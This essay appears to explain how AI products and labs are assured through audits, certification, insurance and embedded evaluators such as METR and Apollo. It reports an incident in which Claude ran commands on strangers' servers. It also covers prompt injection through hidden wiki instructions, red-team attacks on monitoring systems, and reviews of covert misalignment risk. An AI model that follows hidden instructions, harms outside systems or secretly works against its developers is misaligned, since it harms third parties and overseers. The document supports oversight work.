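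A company certified for good management can also have bad incidents. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 Claude ran commands on strangers' servers during internal work. The certification did not guarantee containment, and a buyer who took it as proof of that would have been wrong.

### One developer goes through certification

Suppose the HR chatbot's developer, a firm of 60 people, wants to sell to a bank, and the bank asks for proof of security. The developer first decides what the auditors will examine. It might include the chatbot's servers and leave out the connectors to email and file storage, which a small team added in a hurry. The report describes this scope, so the bank should check the scope before reading the auditor's opinion.

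For SOC 2, the developer writes down its controls, for instance that it removes access within a day when someone changes jobs. If it made 400 such changes in six months, the accounting firm might check the dates on 25 of them. If one change in ten was late, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including a late one, which the firm would list as an exception. If one in 50 was late, the sample would miss the problem about 60% of the time. A clean report is therefore good evidence that the developer usually removes access on time, but it is weak evidence about any particular account, and an intruder needs only one that was forgotten.

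For ISO/IEC 42001, the certification body first reads the developer's documents, then interviews staff and inspects records. The auditor checks that the developer has assessed the risk of hidden instructions, chosen a response (here, an approval step for outgoing email) and put someone in charge of it. The auditor can confirm that the developer planned and reviewed this step, but doesn't have to test it by hiding an instruction in a wiki page and seeing whether an email goes out, so a firm with excellent records could pass even if its approval step doesn't work.

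With that certificate, the developer can enter STAR for AI. It publishes its answers to the alliance's questionnaire in a registry, where the bank can compare them with those of other suppliers. The answers are still self-reported, though a false answer is riskier in public than in a private questionnaire.

The AIUC-1 testers should find the broken approval step. They attack the chatbot, including through its tools, and the developer fixes what they find before the auditor signs off.

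The bank then installs the chatbot and connects it to a shared drive that happens to hold the pay file. Nobody has assessed this setup, because the testers attacked the product as the developer had configured it. The bank still has to manage its own hidden instructions and decide what the chatbot can open.

### What insurers know about AI losses

In principle, an insurer's opinion is more credible than an auditor's, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, while an auditor collects the fee whether or not the system later fails.

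Many insurers would rather not insure AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. General liability policies usually leave data theft to separate cyber policies anyway, so the new clauses matter more to a company whose chatbot defames someone than to the victim of the payroll theft. That victim should check its cyber policy for similar wording and ask whether the policy covers a theft in which no one broke in and the company's own software sent the file with valid credentials.

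Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, offers policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. In early 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. Insurance was tied to testing as early as the 1890s, when American fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became UL because they wanted to reduce their losses from fires started by electrical equipment.

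A buyer who wants to know which of two suppliers is safer would learn more by asking its own insurer for two quotes, one with each supplier's product, than by comparing the suppliers' premiums, because its own quotes would reflect its own loss. Suppliers rarely publish their premiums, and the price of a supplier's liability policy depends on what the supplier would owe. If an insurer quotes one developer $20,000 for $1 million of cover and another $50,000 for the same cover, it probably considers the second a good deal riskier. But a dangerous supplier may also be cheap to insure if its contracts limit its liability to a year's fees.

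Insurers have very little loss data for setting premiums. Counts of incidents, like those behind OWASP's ranking, don't include the cost of each incident or the number of companies that had none. If certified suppliers suffered a serious theft in 5% of years and uncertified ones in 10%, an insurer would need to follow about 430 of each for a year to have a good chance of confirming the difference. If the rates were 0.5% and 1%, it would need about 4,700 of each. By the time it had collected that much data, the suppliers would have changed their models several times.

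Even data on many small losses wouldn't prepare an insurer for a flaw in one popular model that harmed thousands of policyholders in the same week. Fire insurers avoid such simultaneous losses by not insuring every building on a street, but an insurer of AI products can't easily find customers who all use different models.

An insurer's discount for a certified supplier adds little information beyond the certificate, because the insurer has little other evidence. Insurers will be able to add more once they have paid enough claims to see which certified companies failed. They could do this sooner by pooling anonymous claims records that include the model version and the cause of each loss.

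### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

Auditors and insurers do not normally see how an AI company trains its models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit whose president had testified to the Senate, now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

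Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic usually withholds details of its models' architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work with its competitors. It sometimes shares these details after an internal review, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other METR employees who work with Anthropic on separate projects can't see what the six evaluators see.

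Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified. CNA says Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Talks with Anthropic then became more open.

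METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval to publish. Readers of any outside review of Anthropic should therefore check which tier its writers were in.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic also entered the arrangement voluntarily, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

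Small teams can still find faults, though Krell is right that six people will leave most of the company unexamined. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week test at OpenAI. As with any red teaming, buyers should give a clean report from such a team much less weight than a critical one.

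Resident evaluators can also lose a builder's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but its staff had far more to protect by October.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes narrower assignments. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own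 alignment tests.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to independent judgement.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

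| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside the closed categories | Freely with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
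| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Using what staff say | Subject to the general limits on publication | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can criticise in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

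The rule on staff conversations is the weakest part of Apollo's terms. An employee may be the only source for a claim that a team ignored an alarm, and OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is much better than silence, but readers would still not know what the employee said.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of standards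 is a fair explanation for a modest start, but Anthropic gave more access a month earlier under the same conditions. Slack access matters because, before the Hugging Face break-in, what one OpenAI team had noticed didn't reach the managers who needed to know. Assessors could notice a gap like that by reading internal messages, but probably not from selected records alone.

### METR's verdict on a risk report

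Five days after Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

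Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

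The two judgements are consistent, because a model that can't carry out a complicated deception is fairly safe even if nobody is watching it well. That safety lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as its first limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and it also says that abilities might change suddenly with scale. A reader who took from the review only that METR agrees the risk is low would miss that this agreement might not hold for the next release.

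Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it offered employee-level access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after its feedback.

The review covered what a model might do of its own accord, not what an attacker could make it do, so it does not help the buyer of an HR chatbot assess the risk from hidden instructions in a wiki page. It is more relevant to outsiders like Hugging Face, because weak monitoring makes it more likely that agents will do damage before anyone at the company notices.

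In November, METR reviewed another section of the same report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research, this time with access to a private version and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

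METR's better access came with more redaction. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of evidence that the public can't see, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's reading.

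### Who chooses and pays the judge

The usual complaint about auditors is that the company they examine pays them and can replace them the next year. The standard example from accounting is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts.

There is also experimental evidence from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and suspiciously many readings fell just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that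 a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. Certificates for AI could work the same way, with suppliers paying into a fund and the scheme assigning the auditor.

METR avoids one conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. Donations and public grants fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on access has a reason not to lose it. The October review, published five days into the new arrangement, is some evidence that METR will publish criticism anyway.

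Other evaluators have more money at stake. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is due to test Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on safeguards. Anthropic's own conditions for frontier evaluators rule out financial dependence. Accenture is so large that $1 billion may not make it dependent, but it is hard to regard a partner on that scale as disinterested.

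Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state. Unlike companies in voluntary arrangements, these developers can't stop inviting auditors after a bad report. The law covers only the few companies that train the most capable models, so the small firm that built the HR chatbot would not need an audit. The firm's customers could still benefit if the audits cover how the model's maker protects its systems. The Gujarat results suggest that the audits' value will depend heavily on who picks the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

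### Old certificates and unsettled methods

A SOC 2 report covers a past period. If that period is January to June and a bank asks for the report in October, the supplier will often add a letter stating that nothing important has changed since, but this is only the supplier's own claim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can remain valid through several generations of models. This matters less than it seems, because certification is based on how a company manages change, not on any particular model.

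Certificates based on attack tests go out of date faster. AIUC-1's three-month testing interval is reasonable for a product that changes slowly. But if the model provider replaces the model the week after a test, the customer may rely on an outdated result for almost three months. The buyer could ask the supplier to name the model version the testers attacked, and to repeat the tests on hidden instructions before it switches models.

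Resident evaluators are closer to the work, but publication still takes time. METR's November review covered models from 15 July, almost four months earlier, although METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Evaluators inside the company could warn its managers much sooner than they can warn the public.

The lack of agreed methods is harder to fix. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited access, limited information and little time, and that no common framework exists for describing their access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Two evaluators can therefore both report finding no serious problem, even if one had access to the training data for a month and the other could only use a chat window for a weekend. Charnock and colleagues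 propose classifying access so that readers can tell such reports apart.

Methods for auditing management are better established, since accountants and certification bodies have examined records for decades. Methods for testing an AI agent by attacking it are the least settled, although these tests would reveal whether a hidden instruction can make the agent empty the payroll folder. Suppliers therefore have a reason to buy the certificates that are easiest to audit. A buyer can counter this by asking for the testers' own report, including which tools the testers could reach and which parts of the product they never touched.
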